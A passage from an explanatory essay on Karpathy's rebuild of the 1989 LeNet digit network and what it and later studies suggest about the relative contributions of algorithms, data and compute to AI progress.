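Within six years, the group had reached error rates around or below Karpathy's without Adam or dropout. That doesn't make the modern techniques redundant, because LeNet 1 needed eight times as many labelled digits to get about the same error as Karpathy's final network, and LeNet 5 had six times as many parameters. LeNet 5 also combined a larger network with distorted copies, so we can't tell from its 0.9% error how much each contributed. The test sets differ too, with 10,000 digits in 1995 and 2,007 for Karpathy, which is too few for the gap between 1.7% and 1.59% to be meaningful.

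The gap between LeNet 1 and the rebuilt baseline is harder to attribute to chance. LeNet 1 made over a third fewer errors with similar amounts of data and only a third of the parameters. Its added layers, which average neighbouring values, probably explain part of the gap because they make the exact position of a stroke matter less. Its input digits also filled a 16 × 16 field, while Karpathy's were smaller and coarser. But the AT&T team also trained its networks with curvature estimates that Karpathy left out, and his starting weights were very probably too large. If these choices made his baseline worse, some of the 60% came from fixing problems in the rebuild rather than from improving on the 1989 network.

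## What does the experiment say about algorithms, data and compute?

AI improves through better methods, more data and more computing power, and forecasters disagree about how much each contributes. Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network partly as a case study of this question. He concluded in his 2022 post that better methods helped a lot and more data helped modestly, but that large further gains would need a bigger network, and so more computing power than 1989 computers could provide.

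Karpathy tested his claims about methods and data. His claim about compute is an expectation, because he never trained a larger version of the network. He had run out of easy improvements at 32 misses, and he noted that many later inventions, such as residual connections and normalisation layers, mainly keep much larger networks stable during training. AT&T's larger LeNet 5 had a lower error, which fits his view, though size was not the only difference.

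Karpathy went further in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, an essay for the Progress Forum, where he wrote that computing infrastructure and software have set the upper limit on deep learning for decades. His example is AlexNet, which greatly improved photograph recognition in 2012 with a design and training method that LeCun would have found very familiar in 1989. Karpathy was inclined to credit the improvement to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, and who built the web services that helped researchers collect and label the photographs.

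By October 2025, Karpathy was dividing the credit more evenly. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that algorithms, data, hardware and software all have to improve together and that their contributions are "surprisingly equal". He cited the 1989 experiment in support, but his account differed slightly from his post. He recalled ten times more data instead of seven, and he counted dropout and longer training as gains made after the error rate had halved, when they were part of the 60% reduction.

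Karpathy's judgement that algorithms, data and compute contributed equally comes from about 15 years in the field, and the experiment doesn't show that they did. Once the modern changes were in place, seven times more data removed only 7 of the remaining misses, and he never measured the effect of a bigger network.

### The forecast for 2055

Karpathy also projected the pattern another 33 years ahead, to 2055. Large vision networks in 2022 had about a million times as many parameters as the 1989 network and did about ten million times as many multiplications per image. He wrote that if the same lessons held, networks in 2055 would work in basically the same way, but they and their datasets would be around ten million times larger. People would be able to train a leading 2022 network in about a minute on a personal device. Changing details such as the loss function and the optimiser would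 roughly halve its errors, and further gains would again need more data and bigger computers.

The predicted halving has the least support, since it comes from one small network on one easy task. The digit experiment gives no reason to expect the same fraction for a different kind of system 33 years later.

Karpathy expected a bigger change in how people use neural networks. He predicted that a few institutions would train large general models, most other people would adapt or prompt them, and by 2055 hardly anyone would need to train a network for a single task. Much of this is already ordinary in 2026, when people ask general-purpose models in plain language to write code or read a document. But small networks still make sense for high-volume work. The 1989 network needs about 64,000 multiplications to read a digit, while a standard language model with a billion parameters needs about a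 billion for every word or so it processes. Karpathy allowed for this, since he expected people to use large models to produce smaller, specialised ones.

### From fewer errors to compute saved

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by the compute a new method saves at equal performance. If the old method needs compute *C* to reach a given level of performance and the new one needs *C*/*f*, the gain is *f*. We can't work out *f* from a 60% cut in errors unless we also know how quickly the old method's errors fall with more compute.

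On Karpathy's 7,291 training digits, *f* may not exist. Extra passes did not substantially help the baseline, so perhaps no amount of training would have brought its error down to 1.59%. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) notes that the gain is undefined when the old method levels off before reaching the target.

Given more data, the baseline reached 2.74% error after 5 million presentations of a digit. The version with AdamW and one-pixel shifts reached 2.19% after about 437,000, roughly one-eleventh as many. Allowing for AdamW's extra arithmetic, it used about one-ninth of the compute. This comparison is rough because Karpathy published only the final error rates. Either network may have reached 2.74% well before its last pass, so the true reduction in compute could be larger or smaller.

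Another approach is to ask how much more data the baseline would need to match the modern version. In many learning tasks, error falls roughly as a power of the number of training examples *D*:

$$E(D) = aD^{-b}, \qquad m = \left(\frac{E_{\text{old}}}{E_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/b}$$

Here *m* is how many times more data the old method needs. The baseline's two results, 4.09% with 7,291 digits and 2.74% with 50,000, give

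$$b = \frac{\ln(4.09/2.74)}{\ln(50{,}000/7{,}291)} \approx 0.208, \qquad m = \left(\frac{4.09}{1.59}\right)^{1/0.208} \approx 94$$

So the modifications would be equivalent to having about 94 times as much data, or some 680,000 digits. Keysers (2006), in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, reports a rule of thumb that ten times as much training data roughly halves the error. Under that rule, *b* is about 0.301 and *m* is about 23, which corresponds to 170,000 digits.

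Neither figure is reliable, because dividing by a small *b* in the exponent magnifies any error in it. If the baseline had missed 71 digits, as in the rerun of Karpathy's script, instead of 82, the first method would give about 400 times more data. Fund's classroom results give 74 times more if the training sets were the same size as Karpathy's.

The power law is also an assumption, because some power law fits any two such points exactly. Karpathy trained the baseline for 100 passes on the larger set and 23 on the smaller one, so the longer training might explain part of the improvement. The baseline mislabelled 2.03% of its 50,000 training digits. Test error seldom falls much below training error, so the same network trained in the same way might not reach 1.59% however many digits it was trained on.

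### Estimates from larger systems

Other researchers have estimated compute savings directly. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. In 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to many image classifiers and estimated that better algorithms halved the compute required about every nine months. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar approach to text and estimated a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

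Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to avoid depending on any single test. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score, and related this score to training compute *F*:

$$\text{capability} = k \ln F + b$$

In this formula, *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. They compared models of different sizes within each of three Llama families, whose members share the same methods and data, and estimated an average *k* of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6, each year.

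The three families gave very different values of *k*, so the estimates range from no saving to a 50-fold saving a year. The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues call this assumption a crucial shortcoming, but they didn't have enough data to test it.

### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues tested it by training small language models. They removed modern features, such as the newer activation function or optimiser, one at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most features saved less than half the compute. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain at small scale, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate gains.

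They then trained two designs at a range of sizes. One was the LSTM, an older network that reads text in order and carries a memory forward. The other was the Transformer, the design behind current language models, which can draw on all the earlier text at once. Subtracting 1.9, the part of the loss that they assumed no model can remove, they fitted these curves:

$$L_{\text{LSTM}} - 1.9 = 39.7\,C^{-0.067}, \qquad L_{\text{Transformer}} - 1.9 = 86.2\,C^{-0.093}$$

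The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows, so its advantage grows too. At equal loss, the advantage is proportional to *C*<sup>0.28</sup>, where *C* is the LSTM's compute, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in *C*. It is estimated at about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer was new.

The other innovation whose gain depends on scale is a better way to divide compute between a larger network and more text. In 2020 researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most extra compute into larger networks. The 2022 Chinchilla paper showed that the amount of text should grow as fast as the network. Following the 2020 recommendation wastes little compute at moderate scale but more and more in very large training runs.

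For models at 2023 compute levels (about 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations), Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 352-fold gain from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold from everything else. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold. The first two innovations are scale-dependent and together account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, the usual way to divide gains that multiply. The first version of the paper, from November 2025, put this share at 91% in a projection to the 2025 frontier, according to a summary by MIT FutureTech, the group behind the work.

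The total depends heavily on the fitted curves. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860, although the two innovations still account for most of the gain.

The distinction matters because a scale-dependent method can look like continual invention. If a company invented nothing after the Transformer but kept training bigger ones, its algorithms would seem to improve every year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with earlier Transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with figures from the paper's first version. The gain between 2017 and 2025 was 21,400-fold with compute growing as it did, but would have been only 155-fold with compute fixed at 10<sup>18</sup> operations.

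### Why 9,760 parameters can't show these gains

By a rough count, the final version of Karpathy's network took about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations to train. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their curves to runs starting at about 10<sup>16</sup>, tens of thousands of times more. If those curves held at much smaller scales, they would cross at around 10<sup>13</sup> operations, below which the LSTM would be the better design. This is only an illustration, because reading digits is a different task from predicting text, but it is consistent with Karpathy's miniature vision transformer doing worse than the convolutional network.

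Someone who judged the Transformer by such a test would have rejected the innovation that the MIT analysis found most valuable. The experiment also couldn't show the benefit of the Chinchilla correction, because Karpathy kept the network's size fixed and so couldn't improve how compute was divided between model size and training data.

A very small experiment can also exaggerate a method's value. Dropout helped Karpathy's network, which was overfitting a few thousand digits. Gundlach and colleagues trained on so much web text that overfitting was minimal, and found that dropout made their LSTM worse. But they also found that Adam's advantage over plain stochastic gradient descent stayed about the same across the sizes they tested, so a small experiment can in principle detect that kind of gain.

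### The dispute over what drives progress

Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 and 2025 estimates above, accepts the MIT analysis's main point about scale. But in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he objects that it extrapolates from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude of compute. How much gains depend on scale might itself change over that range.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, drew on the MIT results in an essay revised in February 2026. He argued that core learning methods have contributed the Transformer plus perhaps another tenfold gain since 2018, much slower progress than popular estimates imply. One critic replied that the experiments covered only about six innovations, while the published recipes for recent Chinese models contain dozens more. Hans Gundlach answered that the paper set out to explain progress only up to 2023, before most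 of those innovations. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it doesn't establish how fast methods have improved since 2023.

Another reply concerned what counts as an algorithm. When a model produces its own training examples, the improvement comes through data, but a new method created the data. Karpathy's one-pixel shifts are similarly hard to classify, since he counted them as a modern technique although they work by varying the data. If they count as data instead, more than half of the net reduction in misses would be credited to data rather than algorithms.

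Data may well account for most of what people call algorithmic progress in language models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of methods and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10<sup>19</sup> operations, the newer text improved results as much as 12 times more compute would, and the newer methods as much as 3.7 times more. Together they matched only about 15 times more compute, far less than the 44 times that multiplying the two gains would give.

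Patel and Han warn that carefully filtering text probably helps small models most, since large ones have the capacity to learn from messier data. They also think better methods were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that a comparison at fixed compute can't measure.

| Estimate | Basis | Compute efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
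| Erdil and Besiroglu | image classifiers | 2.5× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | language models, extrapolated to 2023 compute | 2.1× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | combined benchmarks | 6× (range 1–50×) |
| Patel and Han | small language models, methods and data, 2019–2025 | 1.6× |

The rates differ partly because they measure different things. Only the last comes from experiments in which researchers varied methods and data separately, and it applies only to small models.

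Recent evidence from industry favours algorithms more strongly. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. He reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. According to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks.

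This weakens the idea that capabilities improve only when training runs grow. It doesn't refute the MIT analysis, which covers an earlier period and leaves out reinforcement learning. Methods that work well at 10<sup>25</sup> operations may depend on that scale, and researchers need a great deal of compute to find them. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

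The dispute also affects forecasts of what would happen if AI systems took over AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Progress might then slow if past gains came mostly from growing compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees with the direction of this argument but expects the effect to be small. Companies probably compare new methods with those of a few months or a year earlier, so compute has had little time to grow and inflate the measured gain. In his hypothetical example, a year's new methods look 3.3 times more efficient at the new model's scale and 2.5 times more efficient at the old model's. Companies haven't published the figures that would show whether the real difference is this small.

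### What each side can take from the digits

Those who stress algorithms can point out that Karpathy's changes helped more than a sevenfold increase in data. This is good evidence that a small, fixed network can have a lot of unused potential, which people may discover only decades later.

Those who stress compute can reply that the improvements soon ran out. Karpathy had 33 years of research to draw on, and most of the inventions that made modern AI possible were of no use to a network this small. However, to show that a lack of compute limited the network, he would have needed to train larger ones on the same digits.

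His gain is a poor measure of the speed of algorithmic progress because the experiment leaves out the methods that help only at scale. Even if the modifications had the same effect as 94 times more data, the gain would average only about 15% a year over 33 years, far below the main estimates in the table.
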